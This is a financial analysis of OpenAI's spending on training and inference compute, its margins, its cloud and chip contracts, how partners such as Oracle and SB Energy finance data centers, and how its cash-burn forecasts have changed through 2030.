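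Developing a model takes much more computing than the training run that produces it. Researchers first run many smaller experiments to find out which data and methods work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calls some of these "derisking runs" and counts them separately from the final run. After the final run, researchers train the model further, for example to make it better at following instructions.

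OpenAI decides how large this bill will be, since it could train either one big model a year or three. But it has to reserve the chips long before it uses them, so it can't easily reverse the decision. Competition also pushes the bill up. The Wall Street Journal found that each step up in performance costs more than the one before, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology site.

Inference costs rise with use because a model writes its answer in small pieces, and the chips do a round of calculations for each one. A long answer therefore costs more than a short one.

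OpenAI still has to guess in advance how much inference capacity it will need. In 2025 it guessed too low and had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice, The Decoder reported. Its inference costs quadrupled that year. If it had guessed too high, it would have paid for idle chips, although researchers could have used some of them, since the same chips can often handle both inference and research.

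OpenAI pays for free users' inference and earns only advertising revenue from them. That cost is uncertain. Sacra puts total inference at $8.4 billion in 2025. OpenAI calculates a *compute margin*, which Fortune (2025) describes as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* that this margin rose from about 52% at the end of 2024 to about 70% in October 2025. If it averaged 60% over 2025, inference cost OpenAI about $5.2 billion for paying users and the other $3.2 billion for free users.

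Serving each of OpenAI's roughly 850 million free users costs a little under $4 a year. OpenAI forecast $3.50 in advertising revenue per user in 2026, which would have covered most of that cost, but it will probably earn only about a third of the forecast. Free users are therefore still a net cost, though a small one compared with research.

Sacra's figure exceeds the entire $7.5 billion cost of revenue in OpenAI's audited accounts, so it may be too high, or OpenAI may record some inference costs elsewhere. OpenAI paid Microsoft $527 million under sales and marketing in 2025, according to Zitron, which could include the cost of running ChatGPT for some free users.

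### Gross profit and research in early 2026

*Gross profit* is revenue minus the cost of revenue, and *gross margin* is gross profit as a share of revenue. OpenAI's cost of revenue is mostly inference. The table shows its results for the first quarter of 2026, as reported in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). The gross profit and overheads are calculated from the other figures.

| First quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
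|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 |
| Cost of revenue | −3.5 |
| **Gross profit** | **2.2** |
| Research and development | −8.6 |
| Sales, marketing and administration | −2.9 |
| **Operating loss** | **−9.3** |

In the first quarter, OpenAI made a gross profit of $2.2 billion, a margin of 39%, and spent almost four times as much on research and development. At that margin, it would have needed about $22 billion of revenue to cover the research. Dina reported that revenue had reached $10 billion by the third quarter, but at the same margin that would produce only $3.9 billion of gross profit, less than half of OpenAI's first-quarter research spending.

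OpenAI showed investors its profitability both with and without research computing costs. Without those costs, the company expected a small pretax operating profit in 2026, according to Digital Today. But in the first quarter, OpenAI would have lost $0.7 billion even with all research and development costs left out, including researchers' salaries. It would have made a profit if stock-based pay were also left out, so the forecast may have used an adjusted measure.

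Computing is also only part of research spending. In 2025, $10.6 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending, or 55%, went to Microsoft. Much of the rest was presumably staff pay, although other computing suppliers may have received some of it. If 55% of research spending also went to computing in the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent about $4.7 billion on research computing that quarter.

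The trend in gross margin depends on the measure. The first-quarter margin of 39% was up from 33% a year earlier, 龙 writes. But OpenAI's audited accounts imply a margin of 43% for the whole of 2025, which would make 39% a decline from the later part of that year. OpenAI also gives investors an adjusted gross margin, which fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to CGTN (2026). The audited accounts show a rise over the same period, from 28% to 43%. None of the press accounts explains the adjustments, so a claim that OpenAI's margins are improving or getting worse means little unless the measure is specified.

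OpenAI expects much better margins than any of these. In February, it forecast margins of 52% to 67% for the coming years, The Decoder reported. Successful software companies usually have gross margins above 70%, because serving one more customer costs them very little.

### How the spending divides

The most detailed forecast of OpenAI's computing costs, from February 2026, put training and running models at $665 billion through 2030. Nearly $440 billion of that was for training models, which leaves about $225 billion for running them.

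The $665 billion is spending on "the costs of running and training its AI", according to The Information, which first reported the forecast. Some later accounts wrongly call it cash burn. The yearly figures also rule that out, since the same forecast had OpenAI burning $218 billion before 2030, about a third as much. Revenue was supposed to pay for most of the rest.

Training has taken about two thirds of the money in every period for which there are figures:

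| $ billion | Training and research | Inference | Share for training and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Epoch AI | 4.0 | 1.8 | 69% |
| 2025, payments to Microsoft only | 10.6 | 6.0 | 64% |
| 2026, forecasts | 32 | 14.1 | 69% |
| Through 2030, February forecast | 440 | 225 | 66% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The 2025 inference figure is everything OpenAI paid Microsoft under cost of revenue, which may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales. The 2026 row combines a training forecast from The Decoder with an inference projection from Sacra.

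OpenAI has arranged to use 3 gigawatts of Nvidia systems for inference and 2 for training. These systems are only part of its capacity, but the split could mean that inference will take a larger share than in the February forecast.

The 2026 row adds up to $46 billion. That is close to the $50 billion Brockman gave for computing in 2026 when he testified in a lawsuit in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). From that level, computing spending would grow more slowly than revenue to reach the July total. Actual spending in 2026 is probably higher, since The Information reported that it accelerated in the second half. Later growth would then be even slower, unless the $856 billion has also gone up.

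Inference probably accounts for part of the acceleration. In February, OpenAI forecast revenue of $30 billion for 2026, so inference costs of $14.1 billion would have left a margin of about 53%. If the margin stays at 39% on revenue of $35 billion, inference will cost about $21 billion, $7 billion more than projected.

#### Research computing in 2028

OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder. The Wall Street Journal reported a forecast of $121 billion for research computing in 2028. The Journal and The Information probably saw the same forecast, because both give an expected cash burn of $85 billion for that year.

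If the training and research figures cover the same things, they total $218 billion for 2026 through 2028. That leaves about $222 billion of the $440 billion for 2029 and 2030, or an average of $111 billion a year. Training spending would roughly double in 2027, almost double again in 2028, and then stop growing or fall.

This matters because OpenAI expected positive cash flow in 2030, which is easy to project if research spending stays flat while revenue keeps rising. Keeping it flat will be harder if competitors are still training larger models, and their behavior so far gives little reason to expect them to stop. But OpenAI controls this part of its budget, so it could choose to hold research spending flat if investors insisted.

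#### Applying the split to the July total

At the February proportions, about $566 billion of the $856 billion would go to training and $290 billion to inference. As a check on the inference figure, gross margins between 52% and 67% on total forecast revenue of $840 billion would put the cost of serving customers between $277 billion and $403 billion. The cost is probably towards the lower end, since OpenAI expects most of the revenue in later years, when its margins are presumably highest. So $290 billion for inference is plausible, if a little low.

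If the margin stayed at 39% for five years, serving customers would cost about $512 billion, which is $222 billion more than the estimate based on the February split. The difference equals 80% of the projected cash burn. OpenAI could offset some of it by training less, but it would then have to cut research by more than a third.

### What a gigawatt costs

Companies measure data centers by the electrical power they can use. A gigawatt is enough for roughly 800,000 American homes. According to CGTN, Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI had committed to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing resources. That is about $47 billion per gigawatt, most of it for chips and servers and the rest for things like buildings, cooling and power equipment.

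OpenAI rents most of its capacity, so it pays the owner a yearly price instead. A rough calculation shows what an owner would need to charge for one gigawatt, assuming that it wants its money back in five years, borrows at 8% and pays 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity:

| Yearly cost of one gigawatt | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Recovering $47 billion over five years | 9.4 |
| Interest, on half the original sum on average | 1.9 |
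| Electricity at full power | 0.5 |
| **Total before staff, repairs and profit** | **11.8** |

Electricity is less than 5% of the total, even though the public debate about data centers is largely about power. The chips are expensive and go out of date quickly. An owner could charge less by spreading the cost of the building over twenty years, but few would expect today's chips to earn much rent for that long.

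OpenAI's actual spending fits this estimate fairly well. Its capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* (2026). If it averaged 1.25 gigawatts in 2025, the $17.2 billion it paid Microsoft comes to about $14 billion per gigawatt. That excludes payments to other suppliers but may include some that weren't for computing. If capacity tripled again in 2026, the average would be 3.8 gigawatts, and Brockman's $50 billion would come to about $13 billion per gigawatt.

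One older contract implies a much lower price. *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* gives $30 billion for 4.5 gigawatts. This must be a yearly payment or cover only part of the cost, because building that much capacity would cost about $210 billion. Even as a yearly payment, it is less than $7 billion per gigawatt, about half the other estimates, and seems too little for an owner to recover the price of the chips.

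At $13 billion per gigawatt a year, $856 billion would rent an average of about 13 gigawatts for five years, almost seven times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI spent it all on construction instead, it could build about 18 gigawatts, but none of the $856 billion would be left to run them.

Friar, the chief financial officer, argues that more computing power brings in more revenue. In figures she published in January, revenue grew in step with capacity, at about $10 billion per gigawatt:

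| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, gigawatts | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Annualized revenue, $ billion | 2 | 6 | 20 |

The pattern doesn't show that capacity causes revenue, because a company whose sales are growing will also rent more servers. Revenue was flat in October and November 2026 while spending was rising quickly, which suggests that capacity alone isn't enough. If a gigawatt brings in $10 billion a year and costs $13 billion or more to rent, adding gigawatts at the same revenue and rent makes the deficit larger.

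OpenAI's forecast requires revenue to grow faster than computing costs. In 2026, it would take in $36 billion and spend $50 billion on computing, or 72 cents of revenue for every dollar of computing. The July figures imply 98 cents over the full five years.

### Ways the bill could shrink

New chips usually do more work for the same money, which lowers the cost of each answer. Together with better software, they have already helped OpenAI a lot. Muppidi's figures imply that it spent about 65 cents on computing for every dollar from paying users in January 2024, and only about 30 cents by October 2025. Yet its total inference bill quadrupled in 2025 because people used the models so much more. Cheaper computing may well increase usage and the total bill again, particularly with agents, since many uses for them cost too much today.

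OpenAI is also developing its own chip, probably the one called Jalapeno, with the semiconductor company Broadcom. Nvidia sells its chips for far more than they cost to make, and a company that designs its own can avoid some of that markup. It has to pay for the design first, so it saves money overall only if it uses the chip in very large numbers, as OpenAI certainly could. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI was developing its own chips and data centers to control what it spends on renting servers.

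The chip will probably help more with inference than with training. Inference repeats similar calculations billions of times, so engineers can design a chip around them. Researchers keep changing how they train models, so they need more flexible hardware. OpenAI said in a statement about its suppliers that it trains its models on Nvidia chips and uses them for most of its inference.

This limits the savings. If OpenAI moved half of its inference to its own chip over the five years and cut the cost of that half by 30%, it would save about $44 billion on an inference bill of $290 billion, or 5% of the $856 billion. A chip that also worked well for training could save far more, but there is no sign yet that OpenAI plans to use one for training.

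Rental prices may be falling too. In early December The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and declining rental rates. Lower rates save OpenAI money only on capacity it hasn't already agreed to rent at a fixed price, which may not be much. According to 龙, OpenAI told shareholders that at the end of 2025 it had committed to buy as much as $665 billion from cloud providers through 2030. That equals the February spending forecast, so either OpenAI had already signed contracts for nearly everything it planned to buy, or someone has confused the commitments with the forecast.

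If the commitments are real and their prices are fixed, only about $191 billion of the July total is still open to negotiation. A 20% fall in rental prices would then save OpenAI $38 billion, compared with $171 billion if none of the spending were fixed. Friar has written that OpenAI commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals", which would leave it more flexible than if it had $665 billion in fixed commitments. That is hard to reconcile with the $665 billion figure unless many of the contracts allow OpenAI to delay or cancel.

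A drop in chip rental prices wouldn't be entirely good for OpenAI. Competitors without long contracts could rent the same chips for less and undercut OpenAI's prices. If weak demand for AI caused the drop, OpenAI's sales would probably suffer too.

### From $600 billion to $856 billion

In February OpenAI tried to reassure investors by telling them that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030. Altman's $1.4 trillion figure had raised doubts about whether the company could ever earn enough to pay for its plans, and the new target was smaller and more closely tied to expected revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*.

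Stan calculates that the July figure is about 43% higher. OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2030 rose by only 25% over the same months, from $280 billion to $350 billion, so the company seems to have almost immediately stopped tying its computing spending to revenue.

However, that conclusion depends on which February forecast is the starting point. The $856 billion is only 29% higher than the $665 billion forecast, roughly in line with the rise in expected revenue. It isn't clear why OpenAI had two forecasts in the same month. The $665 billion figure may include costs other than compute, such as buying training data, or the smaller figure may be a rounder, more cautious number for investors.

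New contracts account for much of the increase. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that the projection had risen from $600 billion to $750 billion because of new agreements with cloud providers, according to OODA Loop (2026). The spending had also caused tension between Altman and Friar. The figure in the July presentation is $106 billion higher than the newspaper's.

"Infrastructure" could account for that remainder. On 22 July, OpenAI announced its first data center as lead developer, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026). OpenAI has committed $20 billion to the Georgia site and contracted for 3.2 gigawatts of power, which will arrive between 2028 and 2032, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI raises its projected compute spending to $750B through 2030* (2026).

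The $20 billion would explain less than a fifth of the $106 billion. But it is only about $6 billion per gigawatt, far too little to fill the buildings with chips. At $47 billion per gigawatt, the complete site would cost about $150 billion. Some of that would be spent after 2030, and partners might pay for some of it, but a project of this size could plausibly explain the whole $106 billion. If so, the July presentation may not show any increase in compute beyond the $750 billion.

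Building its own data centers would also require OpenAI to spend money sooner. Renting a gigawatt of capacity from the middle of 2029 would cost about $20 billion by the end of 2030. Building the same gigawatt and paying for it directly would cost $47 billion by the time the site opened. OpenAI could then use the chips for several years without paying rent, but most of that benefit would come after 2030.

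## The computing contracts and how partners finance them

Another company has to raise the money for a data center, build it and fill it with chips before OpenAI pays any rent. OpenAI's cash burn therefore covers only part of the cost of its expansion, and its suppliers and their lenders carry some of the risk.

### How a data center reaches OpenAI

A developer first secures land, permits and electricity. It then looks for a customer, usually before building much, because lenders want to know whose payments will cover the loans. Once OpenAI has signed, the developer borrows and puts up the buildings. A cloud provider may rent them, install the chips and sell the finished service to OpenAI, or one company may do all of this. OpenAI starts paying when the first part of the site is ready, and the owner uses that money to repay its debt over several years.

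Oracle, a software company that also rents out computing capacity, has campuses in Texas at several of these stages. In a statement on 20 November 2026, Oracle described its Abilene campus, where OpenAI has already trained a model, as nearly complete. The next campus, Shackelford, had all its permits, and Oracle expected to hand over racks of Nvidia chips there within weeks.

Construction on this scale costs far more than Oracle earns. Its operations brought in $32.0 billion in cash in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up*. Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets that year, 162% more than the year before, leaving free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, a six-month period that starts in December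 2027.

Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates that the delay between buying equipment and earning revenue from it is only a quarter or a little more, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch Amid Underwhelming Oracle Quarter, Massive AI Buildout*. But a year's rent covers only a fraction of what a site costs, and Oracle keeps starting new sites.

### One contract in numbers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says a gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $50 billion to build. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), suppliers with five-year contracts charge roughly $10 billion to $19 billion a year per gigawatt.

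Suppose a partner builds one gigawatt between 2027 and 2029 and rents it to OpenAI for $14 billion a year. The partner delivers half of it at the start of 2029 and the other half a year later, and OpenAI rents each half for five years. The table leaves out interest, electricity and staff.

| $ billion | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 to 2034 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments if it builds one gigawatt itself | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
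| OpenAI's payments if it rents one gigawatt | 0 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 49 | 70 |
| OpenAI's payments if it rents two gigawatts | 0 | 0 | 14 | 28 | 98 | 140 |
| Partner's cash flow on one rented gigawatt | −10 | −20 | −13 | +14 | +49 | +20 |

OpenAI would have paid $21 billion for the rented gigawatt by the end of 2030. By the end of 2029, the partner would have spent $43 billion more than it had received, and it would not recover its money until 2033. It would eventually collect $20 billion more than it spent on construction, but about half of that would go to interest at 8%.

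If OpenAI rents two gigawatts instead of building the one it had planned, it gets twice as much computing power. It pays nothing before 2029 and only $42 billion by the end of 2030, $8 billion less than it would have spent on building one. But it owes another $98 billion after 2030.

#### Does this explain OpenAI's forecast?

Between May and July, OpenAI lowered its forecast cash burn for 2026 through 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion, although its computing plans had grown. Stan attributes the decrease to partner financing.

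Company filings and statements confirm that partners borrow, build and deliver in stages. Stan infers that this explains the lower cash burn forecast, but that depends on what the $856 billion for computing includes. If it includes partners' construction spending, the switch in the example would raise planned computing spending from $50 billion to $100 billion while lowering OpenAI's cash burn. If it includes only OpenAI's own payments, the switch would lower both figures, so partner financing couldn't explain why planned computing spending rose while forecast cash burn fell.

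OpenAI's higher revenue forecast could explain the $27 billion improvement in projected cash burn, because extra sales reduce the burn no matter who pays for the data centers. Stan also measures the fall in cash burn from May but the rise in computing from February, so the two changes cover different periods. Partner financing probably keeps the burn well below what it would be without it, but the evidence that it caused the improvement is weak.

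### The main contracts

The sizes of the first four contracts below come from Bernstein's list of OpenAI's cloud contracts, which 杨 (2026) summarizes in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. The three largest contracts typically run for five to eight years.

| Supplier | Size | Length | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Five years from 2027 | First campus nearly complete |
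| Microsoft | About $250 billion | Not disclosed | Signed in October 2025 |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | Five to eight years | Up from $38 billion in November 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Through 2029 | OpenAI can cancel part of it |
| Cerebras | About $20 billion (calculation) | Delivery in stages through 2028 | OpenAI can cancel part of it |
| SB Energy, Ohio | 8 gigawatts | 20 years | Construction had not started in September |
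| Nvidia | Originally at least 10 gigawatts | Not disclosed | Planned $100 billion investment cut to $30 billion |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts | Not disclosed | First gigawatt due from the second half of 2026 |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | Not disclosed | First chips due from the second half of 2026 |

The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's contract with **Oracle** in September 2025, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). TechSpot puts the average payment at $60 billion a year. For 4.5 gigawatts, that is about $13 billion per gigawatt a year, in line with what OpenAI seems to pay elsewhere, so the earlier figure of $30 billion for the same capacity was probably incomplete.

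**Microsoft and Amazon.** OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services when it restructured in October 2025. The Amazon contract has grown the most since then. In November 2025, the investor Tunguz listed it at $38 billion over seven years, and OpenAI has since added about $100 billion.

**CoreWeave and Cerebras.** CoreWeave specializes in renting out AI chips. Its $22.4 billion contract total is an upper limit, and Bernstein warns that CoreWeave can't count on receiving all of it. Cerebras makes chips that let AI models answer users quickly. Its contract was worth more than $10 billion in January, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). That value has since roughly doubled, judging by the combined $42.4 billion for both suppliers in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in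 Signed AI* (2026).

**SB Energy** is a developer owned by SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that also owns part of OpenAI. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would lease 1.2 gigawatts of data center capacity from SB Energy in Texas. In August, it signed a 20-year lease for a much larger site in Ohio, which SB Energy will build, own and operate (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). The Ohio site won't open before 2028, and it depends on a gas power plant that had no financing or construction contract as of September, Latitude Media (2026) reported.

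SB Energy expects its data-center contracts to bring in about $430 billion. Spread over 20 years and nearly 9 gigawatts, that is about $2.4 billion per gigawatt a year, less than a fifth of what Oracle charges. The rent therefore probably covers the buildings and power equipment but not the chips, which OpenAI or another partner would still have to buy.

OpenAI's chip agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom set quantities in gigawatts, but most of the prices are unknown. In 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In early 2026, Nvidia bought a $30 billion stake instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

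AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, at a fixed price of one cent each. Broadcom is helping OpenAI develop its own chips.

The cloud contracts have mostly grown in 2026, and AIStockWire still listed the Oracle and Microsoft deals at full size in November. The biggest cut was to Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, and it didn't cancel any cloud contract.

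### Why the totals differ

Estimates of OpenAI's commitments range from about $600 billion to $1.4 trillion, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion, Altman, 2025 | Spending on 30 gigawatts of computing resources |
| $1.15 trillion, Tunguz, 2025 | Deals with seven suppliers through 2035, including chip makers |
| $750 billion, The Wall Street Journal, July 2026 | Projected spending through 2030, with or without a contract |
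| $730 billion, AIStockWire, November 2026 | Signed cloud contracts at full value, whenever the payments fall due |
| $665 billion, OpenAI's disclosure to shareholders | Commitments to cloud providers at the end of 2025, running to 2030 |
| $614 billion, Bernstein, November 2026 | Payments through 2030 under the agreements it could identify |

Chip agreements account for much of the gap. They make up $540 billion of Tunguz's total, which falls to $610 billion without them. Their values are also rough. Tunguz assumes the Broadcom agreement is worth $35 billion per gigawatt, and the $100 billion for Nvidia is the amount Nvidia planned to invest in OpenAI rather than a measure of OpenAI's purchases.

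Adding chip agreements to cloud contracts can count the same chips twice. If Oracle buys $30 billion of chips for an OpenAI site, it recovers the price through the rent OpenAI pays. A total that includes both the rent and the chip purchase is $30 billion too high.

The estimate by Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler is the most useful for judging how much of the July forecast comes from known deals. He assumes that every identified contract goes ahead as planned. His total is $242 billion below the $856 billion in the July presentation, so OpenAI either has large contracts that outsiders don't know about or still has to sign contracts for more than a quarter of its planned spending.

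Moerdler expects yearly computing payments to peak at $184 billion in 2031, just after the July forecast ends, so the projected $278 billion cash burn through 2030 doesn't include the peak year. The 2031 payments would equal more than half the $350 billion in revenue OpenAI expects for 2030.

Bernstein must also be counting more than the five cloud contracts in the table, because the payments it projects through 2030 and the 2031 peak total $798 billion, more than the full value of those contracts. Leases like the one in Ohio or chip purchases could account for the difference.

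#### The two figures of $665 billion

OpenAI's commitments equal the spending it forecast in February, although a forecast should also include computing that OpenAI hasn't ordered yet. 龙 reports the commitments but doesn't mention the forecast.

The known contracts add up to less than the $665 billion of commitments. The Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave contracts totaled about $610 billion at the end of 2025. At most about $550 billion of that was due by the end of 2030, because the last year of Oracle's contract falls after that. OpenAI would have needed at least $115 billion of other commitments to make up the difference.

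OpenAI may have had unannounced contracts, since private companies don't have to announce every one. But it seems more likely that both figures come from the same OpenAI estimate. 龙 also describes the commitments as an estimate, and OpenAI could have based its forecast on what it expected to pay under existing agreements. That would fit the Journal's account, in which new cloud agreements raised the projection. No press report confirms the connection, but adding the two figures together probably counts the same payments twice.

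### How firm the commitments are

A *purchase commitment* is a contract to buy goods or services in the future. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) notes that it stays off the buyer's balance sheet until the supplier delivers. That is why most of the $665 billion doesn't appear on OpenAI's balance sheet. A *take-or-pay* term makes the customer pay for agreed capacity whether or not it uses it, but the bills start only once the supplier has delivered that capacity (Sean, 2026, *Take-or-Pay vs Purchase Commitment*).

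Construction delays can therefore reduce OpenAI's spending even if its contracts are very strict. If the partner in the earlier example finished both halves one year late, OpenAI would pay $7 billion by the end of 2030 instead of $21 billion. It would also have less computing power to sell, so its revenue might fall too.

According to AIStockWire, neither OpenAI nor its suppliers have disclosed whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of the $730 billion in contracts it has signed. It can cancel part of the remaining $42 billion. 龙's claim that OpenAI must pay the $665 billion regardless of demand is therefore too strong.

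Anthropic has published its contract terms because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. AIStockWire classifies $442 billion of Anthropic's $672 billion in contracts as non-cancelable, but Anthropic can end the main ones if a supplier seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem. OpenAI's contracts may well have similar terms, since a customer is unlikely to agree to pay for a data center that never opens.

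The suppliers' own figures also include a lot of uncertain, distant income. SB Energy reports a $439 billion *backlog* (expected revenue from signed contracts) for its whole business, but expects only about $1 billion of that within two years. It calls the total "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions", according to another *Adding It Up* article by Cape Fear Advisors (2026). According to Mark (2026) in *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*, Oracle expects to earn 13% of its $664 billion backlog, or about $86 billion, within a year.

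### Who loses if OpenAI buys less

Under take-or-pay terms, OpenAI bears the loss if it can pay for capacity but no longer needs it. The terms protect suppliers much less if OpenAI runs out of money, because suppliers would then have to collect from a company that can't pay. The two sides would probably renegotiate long before that, with the supplier accepting a delay or a smaller contract.

The supplier's loss then depends on whether it can find another customer. In the earlier example, the partner has recovered only $21 billion of its $50 billion by the end of 2030. If OpenAI left at that point and the partner rented out the capacity at half the price through 2034, it would end up $4.5 billion short of recovering the full amount. Interest, electricity and staff would make the loss considerably larger.

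In October 2026, a supplier could probably have replaced OpenAI as a customer quite easily. Companies were paying about $40 billion per gigawatt a year for contracts of three to six months, more than twice the price of most five-year contracts. But a supplier may not be able to sell several gigawatts at once on such short contracts. In December, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates, which suggests that the shortage was already easing.

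Moerdler sees little near-term risk for the large cloud providers, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon have many other customers, and their profitable businesses could absorb a loss. Specialist providers are more exposed if the supply of computing catches up with demand, because they borrow at high rates and need customers to keep renting.

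#### Oracle's position

Oracle is large too, but it depends on OpenAI much more. The $300 billion contract equals 45% of its backlog. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Bank of America's analysts estimated that OpenAI made up more than half of an earlier backlog of $638 billion, but Oracle hasn't confirmed the estimate. That share would be more than $319 billion, so the analysts may be assuming that OpenAI has signed further contracts with Oracle.

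Oracle has also already taken on much of the cost. Fortune (2026) warned in February that Oracle had borrowed and built years before it expected the cash from customers. In June, Oracle planned to raise another $40 billion through debt and shares. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that, after selling $20 billion of bonds and shares in November, the company announced that it had all the money it needed for the OpenAI contract and dismissed in advance any media reports to the contrary. This should reassure OpenAI, which needs the data centers, more than Oracle's lenders, who mainly worry about whether OpenAI can pay the rent.

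Part of Oracle's funding is *vendor financing*, in which equipment suppliers let it pay later. OpenAI pays Oracle over several years, and Oracle delays its payments to those suppliers, so a problem at OpenAI could affect companies that have no contract with it. Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk has also suggested that customers could bring their own chips. That would help Oracle's cash flow but hurt OpenAI's, since OpenAI would have to fund the chips much earlier.

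Investors already treat these companies as exposed to OpenAI. On 8 October, when the Financial Times reported the lower figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue, CoreWeave's shares fell 8%, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Other news may have contributed to the declines. None of the three companies mentioned OpenAI in its regulatory filings that day or the next.

### Suppliers that invest in their own customer

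Several of OpenAI's suppliers are either investors in OpenAI or partly owned by it. Critics call this circular financing, because the money a supplier invests can come back to it as sales. If Nvidia invests $30 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI spends it on computing that runs on Nvidia chips, Nvidia reports higher revenue even though no outside customer has paid for anything yet.

SB Energy is the most tangled case. Axios (2026) described it as "awash in a sea of circular financing". Its Ohio project connects four companies:

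- SoftBank controls SB Energy and is a major investor in OpenAI.
- OpenAI is SB Energy's main tenant, has invested $500 million in it and holds warrants for its shares.
- Nvidia supplies the chips for the site, has agreed to invest $3 billion in SB Energy and guarantees part of the project.
- SB Energy has promised to buy at least $50 million of software and services from OpenAI through 2028, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*.

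SB Energy gave OpenAI warrants in return for becoming a tenant, and their value rose from $3.6 billion in January to $5.5 billion at the end of June. The increase accounts for more than half of SB Energy's $3.2 billion net loss in the first half of 2026, although it used no cash. OpenAI gains more from the warrants if SB Energy's market value rises. 李 reports in *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证* that SB Energy's draft prospectus warns that the company depends materially on OpenAI.

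In reply, Cape Fear Advisors points out that such arrangements are common in industries where companies must build long before they earn anything. A supplier may take shares in a customer, or guarantee its lease, because no bank will accept the risk alone. The warrants also work much like a discount for an important first customer. According to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*, SB Energy will subtract the warrants' cost from the rent it reports as revenue, so they don't inflate its sales.

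The amounts partly support this reply. Nvidia's $30 billion is less than 4% of the $856 billion OpenAI plans to spend on computing. Circular investment can help OpenAI start projects sooner, but most of the money has to come from OpenAI's customers and other investors.

The guarantee is more worrying than the share purchases. Nvidia has promised up to $105 billion to support the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio, which SB Energy plans to open in stages from 2028 to 2030, according to *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美 나스닥 상장 추진* (정, 2026). The promise is a *residual value guarantee*, in which the guarantor typically covers the shortfall if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount. If demand for AI fell sharply, Nvidia could lose chip sales, see its OpenAI stake lose value and owe money on the guarantee, all at once.

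SB Energy hoped to go public as early as September at a valuation of about $50 billion, but it postponed the IPO after investors indicated that they would pay less. The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reports that it may wait until 2027.

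## How the cash forecasts have changed, and actual losses so far

OpenAI's forecasts of its cash needs have grown along with its computing contracts. In early 2025, before it signed most of them, the company expected to take in $14 billion more cash than it spent from 2026 through 2030. By July 2026, it expected to burn $278 billion over the same period.

| Free cash flow, $ billion | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total |
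|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | −8 | −20 | −11 | +12 | +41 | +14 (calculation) |
| Third quarter of 2025 | −17 | −35 | −47 | −8 | +38 | −69 (calculation) |
| February 2026 | −25 | −57 | −85 | −51 | +39 | −179 (calculation) |
| May 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | −305 |
| July 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | −278 |
| December 2026 | −45 | −40 | – | – | – | – |

The yearly figures for the first three forecasts come from The Decoder, which took them from reports in The Information. The May total comes from Stan. The calculated totals are sums of rounded numbers, so they could be off by a billion dollars or two.

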